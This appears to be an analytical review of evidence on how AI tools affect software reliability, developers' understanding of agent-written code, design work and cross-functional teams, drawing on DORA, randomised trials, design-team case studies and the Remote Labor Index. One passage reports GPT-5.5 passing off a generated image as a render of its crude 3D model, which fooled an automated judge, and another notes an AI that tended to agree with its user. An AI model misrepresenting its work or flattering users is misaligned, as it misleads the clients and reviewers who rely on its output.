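Code that is harder to work with affects customers when a release breaks something. Google's DORA programme asks about this in its annual survey, and measures both throughput and instability. Throughput covers how quickly and how often a team gets changes to users, and how fast it recovers from a failure. According to RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), instability combines the share of releases that fail with the share that are unplanned fixes for problems in the live product.

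In the 2025 DORA survey, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but also more instability (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). A year earlier, heavier AI use was associated with lower throughput and lower stability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

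DORA's newest report, from 2026, is a guide to calculating the financial return on AI tools and relies on the 2025 survey. In its sample calculation, the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, costing $344,000 in downtime, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The 6% is assumed for the example.

The number of failures is the number of releases multiplied by the failure rate, so when both rise, their effects multiply. For example, a team that releases 100 changes a month with a 5% failure rate has 5 failures. If AI raises its releases to 130 and the failure rate to 6%, it has 7.8, or 56% more. Even at 5% it would have 6.5, so a team that releases more often needs a lower failure rate to give customers the same reliability.

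Survey answers are weak evidence for any of these relationships. DORA compares people who use AI more with otherwise similar people who use it less, and both AI use and results are self-reported. A developer who likes AI may rate everything about her work more highly. Respondents who used AI more also reported better code quality, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in complexity in open-source projects. RedMonk asks whether developers are in a position to judge how well their product or team performs, and whether they would admit to poor results. The finding on instability is somewhat more credible, because enthusiasm for AI would lead respondents to report less instability. But teams that already worked quickly and had unstable releases may also have been the first to adopt AI.

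Harvey and DeBellis also report that surveyed teams gained from AI when they could change one part of their software without disturbing the rest and quickly find out whether the change worked. Teams with tangled systems and slow processes saw little or no benefit.

Spotify's engineers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing how it tests software, monitors live systems and reverses bad releases. This is the company's own account, and there is no comparison to show how much more often things would have broken under the old controls.

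### What developers understand of code that an agent wrote

When a release fails, somebody has to find and repair the fault. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested how well people know the code they produce with an agent. They randomly assigned computer science students at two American colleges to one of two AI tools and analysed results from 54 of them. The students had more than five years of coding experience on average.

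All the students had 50 minutes to build the same small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other group had to write the program themselves, with a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples of up to five lines. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers did not tell the students what would come next.

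Each student then answered twelve questions about their own program, seeing only a few excerpts of it. Some tested recall, such as which functions the program contained, and others tested reasoning, such as what would happen to the page if a particular line changed. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone had only the limited chatbot for this part.

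Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 means about 79% of the people who wrote their own code scored higher than the average agent user. If the tools had the same effect, fewer than two in a thousand such experiments would show a difference this big by chance.

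The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, beginners built games as accurate as those of stronger students but understood their own games less well. So a manager who sees only the finished work could not tell who would be able to repair it.

The result for the added features is harder to interpret. Agent users did slightly better overall because they started from more complete programs, but they did worse than other students whose first versions were equally good. This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because a student who scored poorly with an agent is probably weaker than one who got the same score without one.

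How students used the agent seemed to matter. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes just by sending the next request. But the file-by-file group also knew more to begin with, and both groups are too small for a firm conclusion. Even the file-by-file group scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. The students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower, but still preferred to work with an agent in future.

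Balepur and colleagues studied students doing one small task with a model that was old by late 2026. The students had no reason to learn the code, since they expected never to see it again. An engineer who will be responsible for a payment system for years may read an agent's code more carefully. But a real system is far larger than a game that fits in three files, and few people could read all the code an agent writes for it.

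Code is harder to review when the developer who submits it doesn't understand it. Suppose a colleague submits a new checkout page that sends customers back to the basket, instead of the payment form, when their card is declined. The reviewer can ask why. But if an agent made that choice and the colleague never noticed it, the reviewer has to work out the reason from the code, which slows down review when it is already a bottleneck. In the survey by Fang and colleagues, developers worried more about other people's AI-written code than about their own. Only 25 people answered, but the worry makes sense if submitters often cannot explain the code.

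Urgent repairs put more pressure on whoever is available, especially if that person doesn't know the code. If some customers are charged twice on a Saturday night, an engineer who wrote the payment code may remember that it retries after a timeout and look there first. An engineer who approved the code without reading it closely has to learn it while the fault continues. A company that hires fewer junior engineers may also end up with fewer people who learned its systems by writing them.

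Better agents could make some of this understanding unnecessary, because an engineer can ask an agent to explain the code or find the fault. Complexity may also matter less. He and colleagues point out that the complexity score is meant for code that people write, and it may penalise patterns that a machine can check easily. But the programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite, partly attributes his good results with agents to keeping his code simple enough for them to work in. And an engineer who does not understand the payment code cannot easily tell whether the agent's explanation of the double charge is correct.

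## Experiments on design tasks done with and without AI

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on AI with designers than with engineers, and most measured creativity instead of time. Those that measured time suggest that AI makes people without design training much faster at producing screens and better at producing posters. Experienced designers gain less, and AI slows them down at some stages of the work.

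### Copying a screen with Figma Make

The best evidence on prompt-to-design tools comes from Figma, which makes one of them. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested whether Figma Make speeds up common changes to a screen. The four researchers, all Figma employees, designed the experiment and analysed the data. MeasuringU, an outside research firm, recruited the participants from its own panels and ran the sessions.

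The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers who had at least two years of experience and opened a Figma file at least once a month. Nearly three quarters of the designers used Figma several times a day, compared with 37% of the product managers. The researchers gave Figma Make to a randomly chosen half of each group.

Everyone started from the same screen of a social media app and made three changes, always in the same order. They created a dark version of a post, added a "Help & Support" option to a settings menu, and built a comment panel that opened when someone clicked an icon. Each change had to match a picture of the finished design. People with Make attached the starting screen to their first request, sent as many further requests as they liked, and could finish the work by hand. The others worked by hand, without any AI features.

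A moderator started a timer when the participant was ready and stopped it after checking that the design matched the picture. These times are more reliable than the self-reported hours in some coding trials. But the moderators could see who was using AI, and they decided when each design was good enough, so a slightly lenient or strict moderator could have shifted the results.

The table shows how Make changed the time taken, in minutes and seconds, by people who finished each task. Asterisks mark estimates that could easily be due to chance.

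| | Everyone | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark version | −0:56* | +1:21* | −3:13* |
| Menu option | −2:52 | −1:10* | −4:34 |
| Comment panel | −11:21 | −7:41 | −15:00 |
| All three tasks | −15:08 | −7:30 | −22:46 |

Across all participants, the 15 minutes saved amount to a 27% cut in time. The comment panel took much longer than the other tasks and largely determines that figure, so the researchers emphasise the 20% cut found by weighting the three tasks equally. A 20% cut means people worked about 1.25 times as fast.

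The gain for designers is uncertain. Their estimated saving was 7.5 minutes, or 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 15 minutes. In a second statistical model, the saving was 3 minutes, or 8%, with an interval from about 10 minutes saved to 4 minutes lost. Stewart and colleagues conclude that Make did not reliably save designers time overall, though it did on the comment panel, the hardest task. Designers usually finished each of the two easier tasks in less than nine minutes, so there was little time to save.

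Product managers saved about a third of their time in both models. Without AI, they took an estimated 26 minutes longer than designers with similar backgrounds. With Make, they were only about 4 or 5 minutes slower than designers who worked by hand.

### Who finished the tasks

The times leave out people who failed a task, which matters most for the product managers because only 56% of them finished the comment panel. Make raised their chance of finishing it by 38 percentage points. That implies roughly 9 of the 25 without Make finished, compared with 19 of the 25 with it.

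The 15 minutes that product managers saved on this task come from comparing the few who finished without AI, who were probably the most skilled, with the much broader group who finished with it. If the weaker product managers without AI had kept going until they finished, the average time without AI would have been longer, so the true saving is probably larger. Being able to finish the panel at all may matter more to product managers than the minutes saved.

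Designers showed the opposite pattern on the two easier tasks. Those with Make were an estimated 7 and 11 percentage points less likely to finish them, although both differences could be due to chance. Make sometimes failed to produce an editable design, and designers had to ask again. The researchers counted the time this took, so a more reliable version of the tool might save more time.

### Ease, usability and quality

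Product managers who used Figma Make rated the tasks about 1.3 points easier on a seven-point scale and rated Figma about 15 points higher on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Designers' ratings did not clearly change. Of the 50 people who used Make, 39 agreed that Figma's AI would help them contribute more to design work, and 21 somewhat agreed that they trusted the tool to interpret their intentions correctly.

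The researchers measured quality only by asking people about their own designs. Of the people who used Make, 20% said their designs were much better than what they could have made in Figma outside the study, compared with 2% of those without it. Nearly all of this difference came from the product managers. Those who rarely draw screens may have been comparing their designs with the very poor ones they would otherwise make. The coding trials also showed that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. No independent expert rated the designs, and the moderators checked only whether the designs matched the picture.

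### What the tasks left out

Because every participant had a picture to copy, the trial measured only the last part of a designer's work. A designer working on the online shop's new checkout page would have no such picture. She would have to watch customers use the old page and find out why they leave, fit the new page to the shop's existing buttons, wording and payment system, and agree with the finance team and the engineers on what happens when a card is declined. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lacked the ambiguity, feedback and changing requirements of real projects.

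This limits how much time the measured savings would free over a whole week. Suppose a designer spends 10 of her 40 hours on changes like those in the trial. Cutting that time by 17% would free 1.7 hours, or about 4% of her week. She would gain more if AI also sped up research or reduced meetings, but the trial has no data on either.

### Finding an idea and finishing it

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coming up with ideas separately from carrying them out. In the study, 192 students each designed a poster to promote a small rural county in southeast China. They spent about 10 minutes on ideas and rough designs and about 27 minutes turning one into a finished poster.

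The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One could use Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written requests, only while looking for ideas. A second could use it only while finishing the poster, a third could use it throughout, and a fourth could not use it at all. The 84 design students counted as experts, and the other 108, from subjects such as marketing, counted as novices. Three professional designers, who did not know the study's purpose, scored the work from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance and complexity.

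When students used AI to look for ideas, novelty scores rose by 76%, relevance by 24% and complexity by 97%. This stage also took almost six minutes longer with AI. Experts and novices gained about equally. The percentages are large partly because scores at this stage were low, averaging less than 2 out of 7.

In the finishing stage, AI helped only the novices. Novices with AI improved their scores by 0.5 to 1 point more than novices without it, in about the same time. Design students with AI took about 12 minutes (57%) longer than those without it, and their posters did not improve significantly more.

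Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 working graphic designers and a newer image generator, Midjourney 6.1. The designers created an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area, as part of a real competition. Using AI for ideas raised their scores by 2.3 to 2.7 points and took 12 more minutes. Using it only for finishing took nearly 15 more minutes and raised scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points, which could be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain.

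Professionals who had AI only for ideas lost part of their lead by the final poster. After the first stage, they led those who never had AI by 2.7 points on novelty, but they then improved by 1.1 points less. That left a lead of about 1.6 points, or roughly 60% of the original. On relevance, which measures how well the advertisement serves its purpose, their lead fell from 2.3 points to about 1. The first-stage scores probably overstate the benefit of AI, because an image generator produces a polished picture while a person working by hand has only a sketch. The lead in the final posters is a fairer measure, and it is still considerable.

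The researchers attribute the experts' slower finishing to expertise fixation, the tendency of skilled people to stick to practised methods even when another would work better. Screen recordings partly support this. Professionals who used AI to finish their work averaged 16.3 revisions, compared with 13.0 for those without it, and they said the work was less like their usual routine.

A simpler explanation is that an image generator returns a single flat picture. A designer who wants to move a headline or change one colour may have to rebuild that part by hand, while a novice may not notice the problem or be able to fix it. This would also lead to more revisions, so the number of revisions cannot show which explanation is right. If the flat picture is the problem, tools that produce editable designs should slow experts down less. Designers in the Figma trial worked faster on the comment panel,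 which is consistent with that, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### Heavier AI use and weaker concepts

At the Technical University of Munich, Hohnbaum, Schröder and colleagues examined how well students in design education applied design methods and how good their product concepts were (*More AI means less design?*, 2026). A design method is a set procedure, such as listing a product's requirements and then comparing several concepts against them. Students who applied the methods better produced better concepts, and those who used AI more did worse on both measures.

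AI may have caused the weaker work, for instance if students accepted a plausible concept from a chatbot without comparing it with alternatives. But students who were already struggling may have relied on AI more, and a student who started two days before the deadline would probably use more AI and follow the method less carefully.

AI use can correlate with lower scores even when AI has no effect on them. For example, ten strong students might each use AI for 2 hours and score 80, while ten weak students each use it for 6 hours and score 60, though AI changed none of their scores. Statisticians can adjust for earlier grades, but they rarely have a measure of motivation or time pressure.

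Randomly assigning which design students may use AI would settle whether it weakens their work. Balepur and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with programming students, and those whose agent wrote the code understood it less well. This makes it more plausible that AI also weakens design students' work, but the experiment did not involve design.

A study of professionals has a similar weakness. Cavallin and Spagnol (2026), in *When Designers Sweat*, watched 16 designers use AI for an hour to develop a concept for a hand-held blender. The difficulties designers had in communicating with the tool correlated with the quality of the final design. But this may be because ambitious concepts are both harder to explain to an AI and harder to finish in an hour. The study had no comparison group working without AI, and it included only designers who already used AI regularly and thought it relevant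 to their work.

### Whole projects without a designer

In these studies a person did the design work, with or without AI, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can do an entire project alone. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

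The agent receives the brief and the files and works without asking questions. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good or better. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. Across all agents tested, 46% of the work was of poor quality and 36% was incomplete.

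Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, or about 99 projects, up from 17.9% for the version before it (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). Better models explain much of the rise, but the Center for AI Safety had also improved the agents' working conditions by the time it tested Fable 5, giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work.

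The largest categories in the index are video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. It also includes product design, which Upwork lists separately from website and mobile app design. The results are therefore a better guide to the work of an illustrator or architect than to designing a checkout page.

In 2025 the agents did best at logos, advertising images, audio editing, reports and interactive charts. They did badly at work such as architecture and games, where they had to look at their own output and correct it. For example, some drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketch. Fable 5's floor plans were more accurate, but a client would still have rejected the floor plan, the ring and the animated advertisement that the Center for AI Safety published as examples. Anthropic gives only the overall rate for Fable 5.2, so it is unclear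 which kinds of design improved most.

Work that looks finished can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

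A company that uses an agent therefore has to inspect every result, including those it will reject. Suppose it tries the agent first on each 11.5-hour project, spends 20 minutes checking the result and gives the failures to a professional who starts again. With a success rate of 41.3%, the average project takes

0.33 + 0.587 × 11.5 ≈ 7.1 hours

of human work, a saving of about 38%. Real savings could be larger if the professional can reuse part of a failed attempt. They could be smaller if checking takes longer, because the evaluators had the professional's finished version beside the agent's, and a client would not.

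A model can get much of a design task right and still leave work that a designer has to fix. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

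### Design tasks that nobody has measured

The measured gains are all in work that a designer can produce in one sitting and others can judge immediately. They include building an interactive panel, finding an idea for a poster and, for people without training, finishing that poster. In these experiments, experienced designers gained little or nothing on quick edits or on finishing graphics by hand.

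The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to judge. For the checkout page, this leaves out customer interviews, negotiations with the finance team and the test of whether more people complete their payments. None of the experiments measured whether AI speeds up this work or whether the resulting product works better for its users.

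Most AI design tools help to generate solutions, and few help to discover and define the problem, according to a review by Lee and colleagues cited by Cavallin and Spagnol. One of the few experiments on these early stages of design, by Shin and colleagues in 2025, found no evidence that language models help people reframe a design problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may be out of date. But defining the problem is the part of design closest to a product manager's job, and the time savings in the Figma trial don't show whether AI helps with it.

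## How design teams have changed their daily work

The experiments with designers covered short tasks, so evidence about daily work comes from surveys and companies' accounts of their own design teams. These sources show fairly well how designers use AI, but they are weak evidence that the products have improved.

### What 906 designers reported

Two investment firms, Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, surveyed 906 designers in more than 60 countries in the first quarter of 2026. According to Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026), 91% used AI for design tasks every week, up from 54% a year earlier, and 75% used it daily.

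Both firms gain if companies believe designers need AI. Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech* lists Framer and Stripe among the firm's investments, and both are among the seven companies whose design teams the firms chose for case studies. Foundation Capital describes the respondents as designers "working in tech", so we can probably learn little from the survey about designers at a hospital or a tax office.

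Designers elsewhere seem to use these tools less. The investors' survey found that 85% of designers had tried an AI coding tool or an app builder such as Lovable. Nielsen Norman Group's *AI in UX*, a survey of 521 user experience professionals, found that 47% were using such tools at work in 2026. Part of the gap exists because the investors' survey counted designers who had only tried a tool. The type of employer also matters. In Nielsen Norman Group's survey, 85% of respondents at startups used some kind of AI agent, compared with 42% in government. Older and heavily regulated organisations at a London conference for design leaders were also more cautious, though one insurance company was already rebuilding its core processes around AI (Clearleft's *Where are you on the AI adoption spectrum?*).

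Half of the designers in the investors' study had put AI-generated code into a live product. The share was 68% at early-stage companies and 33% at publicly traded companies, according to Designer Fund and Foundation Capital's *Craft* (2026), a chapter of the full report. Foundation Capital's own summary gives 66% for early-stage companies.

Only 20% of the respondents called themselves design engineers, a job that combines design and programming. Even if all of them had shipped code, at least about 38% of the other designers must have done so too. But the question covers anyone who has ever shipped code, so a designer who once changed the colour of a button counts the same as one who builds whole features.

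Foundation Capital reports that most designers still trust their own judgement more than AI for the final visual polish (81%), creative direction (79%) and understanding what users need (71%). The figure for polish fits the poster experiments, in which experienced designers gained little from AI when finishing their work. The figure for creative direction is more surprising, because AI helped most with the search for ideas in those experiments. Designers may be happy to let AI produce many ideas but still want to choose among them.

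Designers also use AI heavily when defining the problem, a stage that the experiments barely covered. Emami (2026), in *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, surveyed 337 designers and estimated that 87% of those who design screens used AI at this stage, but only 44% used it when developing solutions.

### Satisfaction and isolation

In the investors' survey, 53% of designers said AI had improved their relationship with their work, while 18% said they were less satisfied with their jobs (Artificial Studio, *The year designers stopped being just designers*, 2026). Designers who built things with AI were twice as likely as others to feel more creative and capable. The tools may have caused this, but designers who were already enthusiastic may also have been the first to try building.

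Some of the dissatisfaction comes from working alone. The share who said AI had reduced collaboration rose from 5% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Several designers can work on the same screen in a Figma file and see one another's changes live, whereas coding agents usually run on one person's computer and colleagues see the result later. David Stinnette, a design director at the software company Samsara, described "loneliness replacing the collaborative energy".

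Pressure is another likely cause. Designer Fund reports that 73% of designers felt rising expectations for output, quality and speed, while only 4% of design leaders said their companies had adjusted pay. Nielsen Norman Group found only mild enthusiasm for AI at work, with an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. Of the people who commented, 69% said something negative, often about unreliable output or being told to use the tools.

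### Shopify: from drawings to working prototypes

Shopify, which makes software for running online shops, told its staff in April 2025 that using AI was no longer optional. Designer Fund interviewed its design team about a year later, when roughly 60% of the designers were putting code directly into live products. Shopify calls this a 38% increase since the previous September, which would put the earlier share at about 43% if the increase is relative, or 22% if it is in percentage points.

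Luke Dupont, a senior designer there, had designed a new way for merchants to build their stores inside Shop, the company's shopping app, but his Figma prototype felt "static and not real". Months later he built a working version in an afternoon, using real merchant data and the app's existing components (reusable parts such as buttons and menus). The following Monday he gave his team a link to try instead of slides. He had already worked out much of the idea, so the afternoon is not a fair measure of the time saved.

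Shopify also built tools to make this easier. Quick lets anyone publish a prototype and share it by link, and designers have used it for more than 5,500 sites. Purl opens a copy of the Shop app with one click, so a designer who has never programmed can try changes in the actual code. Designers can also search years of merchant interviews and support records without asking another team.

Colleagues check a prototype by using it, but Designer Fund notes that reviewing designs has become harder. Work that used to be in one shared file is now spread across many people's computers, so the company created an internal site, Artifact, to bring it together. The published account doesn't cover who inspects a designer's code before it reaches customers.

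All the figures here come from Shopify, and an investor in design startups published them. The number of prototypes, like the number of commits, measures activity. Most prototypes are meant to be thrown away, so 5,500 could reflect careful testing of many ideas or a lot of wasted work. It would be more useful to know how many became features and whether merchants used them.

### Who checks a designer's code

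Dune, a data-analysis company, is identifying low-risk changes, such as wording, colours and spacing, that could go live after review by another designer only. This would spare engineers some of the extra reviewing, which matters because review was already the bottleneck in the company data. But even a wording change can be risky. If a designer changes "Continue" to "Pay now" on the checkout page one step before the customer pays, the page misleads customers even though the code works.

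A designer at the trading firm Jane Street uses Claude Code to build features he would once have had to persuade an engineer to try, so colleagues can judge a working version. But he says that when reviewers receive a finished feature, it is unclear whether they may still question what it does or should only inspect the code. If a designer adds a discount-code field to the checkout page this way, the engineer reviewing it may approve correct code for a feature that the product manager had deliberately postponed.

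Designers can also run into difficulties before they write any code. When the payroll company Gusto trained its designers to submit pull requests in December 2025, setting up their computers was "painful", according to Gusto's *Evolving from designers to builders*, but the work led to an easier set-up for everyone.

Smashing Magazine's *The UX Designer's Nightmare* (2026) argues that engineers now have to rework AI-generated code from designers because it ignores the company's conventions, a burden it calls the "Rework Tax". It cites a 23.5% rise in incidents per pull request. That figure is not specific to designers' code, so it can't show that designers caused the rise, but the mechanism is plausible.

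### Sierra: one table in place of eighteen

Sierra, a startup that makes AI customer-service agents, has only a handful of designers and nearly twenty times as many engineers. Its designers used to refine screens in Figma before engineers built them. A layout could look excellent in Figma and then fail with real data, which designer Wayne Fan admits happened to him. Designer Fund's *How Sierra's design team keeps up with an engineering org* describes how the team now makes a rough sketch in Figma, then builds a prototype in Cursor with real data, so the designers know within hours whether the idea works.

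Once AI made it easy to edit the product's code, Fan began fixing small visual faults that engineers posted in a chat channel. He enjoyed it, but concluded that he had become "the 51st engineer" and wasn't helping the other 50 design better. He also noticed that he was accepting the AI's first suggestion when he would once have argued with a colleague about which version was better.

The team then turned to shared components. By December 2025, Sierra's product contained about 18 versions of a data table, each made for a slightly different purpose. The designers replaced them with one flexible table that had sorting, search and page numbers, and extended it when a team needed something more. If customers who use a keyboard instead of a mouse cannot reach the last column, for example, someone can fix the fault once rather than in as many as 18 tables.

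A Sierra designer may now give engineers a component to use in many screens, such as a shared table, rather than a drawing of one screen. Much of the checking happens when designers try a layout on real data and decide what the table should do. They chose this over adding another round of design review. A mistake in the table can reach every screen that uses it.

The evidence again comes from the people who did the work. Sierra's fast growth isn't evidence about its tables, and Designer Fund doesn't report the number of faults or hours before and after the change. Still, the claim that one table replaced about 18 is specific, and the benefit doesn't depend on AI being especially good at design.

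### Why approved components matter when AI draws the screen

Many companies had component libraries long before generative AI. A library contains approved parts and their code, and a design system adds rules for colours, spacing and wording. When people built every screen by hand, a designer or engineer who knew the library would usually notice a part that did not belong. Now someone who has never seen the library can produce a screen in a minute with a prompt-to-design tool.

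Suppose a product manager at the online shop asks such a tool for a new checkout page without connecting it to the shop's library. The page looks finished, but its payment button stays active after the first click, so an impatient customer may send the order twice. The tool marks a declined card only with a red border, which a screen reader can't read aloud. The address form has no space for a flat number, which the warehouse needs. The shop's own button, error message and form already solve these problems. An engineer now has to replace the generated parts, and if nobody notices them, the shop will have two payment buttons to maintain.

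Stripe, which processes online payments, had a milder version of this problem. General-purpose prototyping tools produced screens that looked plausible but broke the company's design rules. Owen Williams, a design manager there, built Protodash, which makes the AI work with Stripe's own components and rules (Ioana, 2026, *how design gets done in 2026, part 3*). It gives a designer or product manager a shareable working environment in about two minutes. Williams, who is rating his own tool, estimates that the result is 80% to 90% of a realistic product.

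AI tools do not always follow a team's design library. Atlassian says its prototyping tools match its design system with about 70% accuracy on the first try when copying a screenshot, and improve with further attempts. If that means 70% of the parts are right, a page with 20 parts would have about six to correct after the first try.

*'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test by DesignVerse, a company that sells a remedy for this problem. Without extra company information, two common coding agents used the correct internal components 55% to 59% of the time. DesignVerse's system, which looks up relevant code and documents first, did so 92% of the time. But it also used a different AI model, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the added information. The 15 codebases were 15 to 20 years old and mostly in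 languages such as Ada and COBOL, so the results are more relevant to old internal systems than to user interfaces.

### What happens when designers need less permission

In *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design*, Budd (2026), a designer who became a startup investor, argues that AI matters mainly because designers now need less permission to fix the problems they notice. Designers have long complained that they would do better work if their organisations got out of the way. For example, a designer may show colleagues a recording of new customers getting stuck on the first screen, and everyone may agree that it is a problem, but the team still carries on with what it had already planned.

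Fin, a customer-service software company formerly called Intercom, decided in June 2025 that every designer should ship code. Ioana reports that all of them had done so within three months. The designers now fix small faults that engineers rarely had time for. Fin's *How we design when the code writes itself* adds that starting a design in code forces earlier decisions and exposes unusual cases sooner.

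Engineers' time was never the only obstacle, though. If the finance team wants fewer refunds and the designer wants a simpler page, a working prototype may make the disagreement clearer, but it doesn't settle it. Product managers have new freedom too, and at Stripe they can now make prototypes without waiting for a designer. Fan's experience at Sierra shows that a designer can spend her days on small repairs while larger problems go untouched.

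The pessimistic view is that being able to build their own ideas will expose weaknesses that designers could previously blame on the organisation. If a designer who always said that engineers had ruined her ideas builds one herself and customers still get stuck, the idea may have been poor. Designers may also get worse at judging ideas if they build the first one that an AI offers. Karri Saarinen, the chief executive of Linear, which makes product-planning software, warns that turning a half-formed idea into code commits people to it before they understand the problem (Designer Fund's *How tech's most craft-obsessed team uses AI*).

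Linear uses AI to question the problem first. Saarinen built a tool that draws on more than 40,000 customer requests to look for the need behind each one. When customers asked for a wiki, a shared collection of pages, the tool suggested that they mainly wanted their documents next to their work. Saarinen then told it to argue against building one, and its objection was that a wiki would make the product unfocused. An AI will nearly always produce an objection when told to, so he still had to judge whether this one was any good.

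Isha Kumar, a designer at Linear, runs only 20% to 30% of her new design work through AI. She found that describing visual ideas in words interrupted her thinking, and that the AI tended to agree with her. Designers can limit the risk by restricting their use of AI as she does, at least where their employer gives them time. This may be harder at a company that measures designers by how much they ship. No study has yet followed designers long enough to show which of Budd's readings is closer to the truth. Nielsen Norman Group found that designers feel less secure in their jobs than product managers do.

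### Designing a pushchair

Designers of physical products, which are harder to change after release, use AI somewhat less. In Emami's survey, 74% of industrial designers used it, compared with about 88% of both product designers and screen designers. The gap was linked to work on physical projects.

The most detailed case is *AI Alchemy* (Prévot, 2025), a master's thesis written at Delft University of Technology with Bugaboo, a Dutch pushchair maker. Prévot built three tools and tried them in live projects. InsightGPT summarised research and imitated different kinds of parent, CreAIte helped designers generate concept images with Midjourney, and RulesGPT answered questions about safety regulations. Over sixteen design sessions, Prévot observed that designers spent less time on research, sketching and looking up rules, and more on asking sharper questions and getting colleagues to agree.

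The tools had clear limits. InsightGPT tended to describe typical parents, and CreAIte mostly produced variations on familiar styles. Designers sometimes had so many pictures to choose from that they made no decision. A simulated parent can produce a request for a pushchair that folds with one hand, but the team still has to watch a real parent fold one while holding a baby.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one company, the student evaluated tools he had built himself, and two of his advisers worked for Bugaboo. His finding that the work went faster rests on observation, usage logs and conversations with the designers, not on a controlled experiment. The thesis dates from May 2025, and the image generators and language models he used have since improved a lot.

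## One person doing work that used to need two specialists

Designers who put code into live products already do part of an engineer's job. AI may also let other specialists take on a colleague's work, so that some tasks need one person instead of two. The best evidence is a randomised trial at a consumer-goods company, a study of programmers' GitHub records and a case study of one engineer at a bank. It suggests that AI makes it much easier to produce a first version of work outside one's speciality, but there is much less evidence that people can judge that version as well as a specialist would.

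### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble, 2024

Procter & Gamble usually develops early product ideas in small teams that combine a commercial specialist with someone from research and development (R&D). In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could stand in for one of the two. They randomly assigned 791 employees to work with or without AI, either alone or in online pairs of one commercial and one R&D specialist.

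The participants spent a day on long-standing problems from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. They could propose a new product, new packaging or a new way of presenting products in shops. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. The best proposals went to the heads of the business units, which gave participants a reason to try.

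The workshops ran from May to July 2024. The AI tool used OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4o in July, and its users had an hour of training. Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores varied among people working alone without AI.

| Group | Proposals | Gain in quality | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
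|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. People working alone scored 0.37 standard deviations higher with AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average proposal written alone with AI beat about 64% of those written alone without it. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

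Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, and a company mainly develops its best ideas. But a pair also uses twice as many people. If two employees each work alone with AI, the chance that at least one of them writes a top proposal is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² ≈ 15%,

the same as for a pair with AI. This assumes that the two proposals are independent, which is too generous, because the proposals written with AI resembled one another more than the others did.

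An earlier draft of the paper reported that people with AI spent 16.4% less time working alone and 12.7% less in pairs. Pairs without AI took about as long as individuals without AI, so one person with AI used roughly 42% as many working hours as a pair without it (0.836 ÷ 2). The published version reports no times, so these figures deserve less weight than the quality scores.

### Technical and commercial proposals

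The evaluators also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff working alone tended to propose market-focused ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

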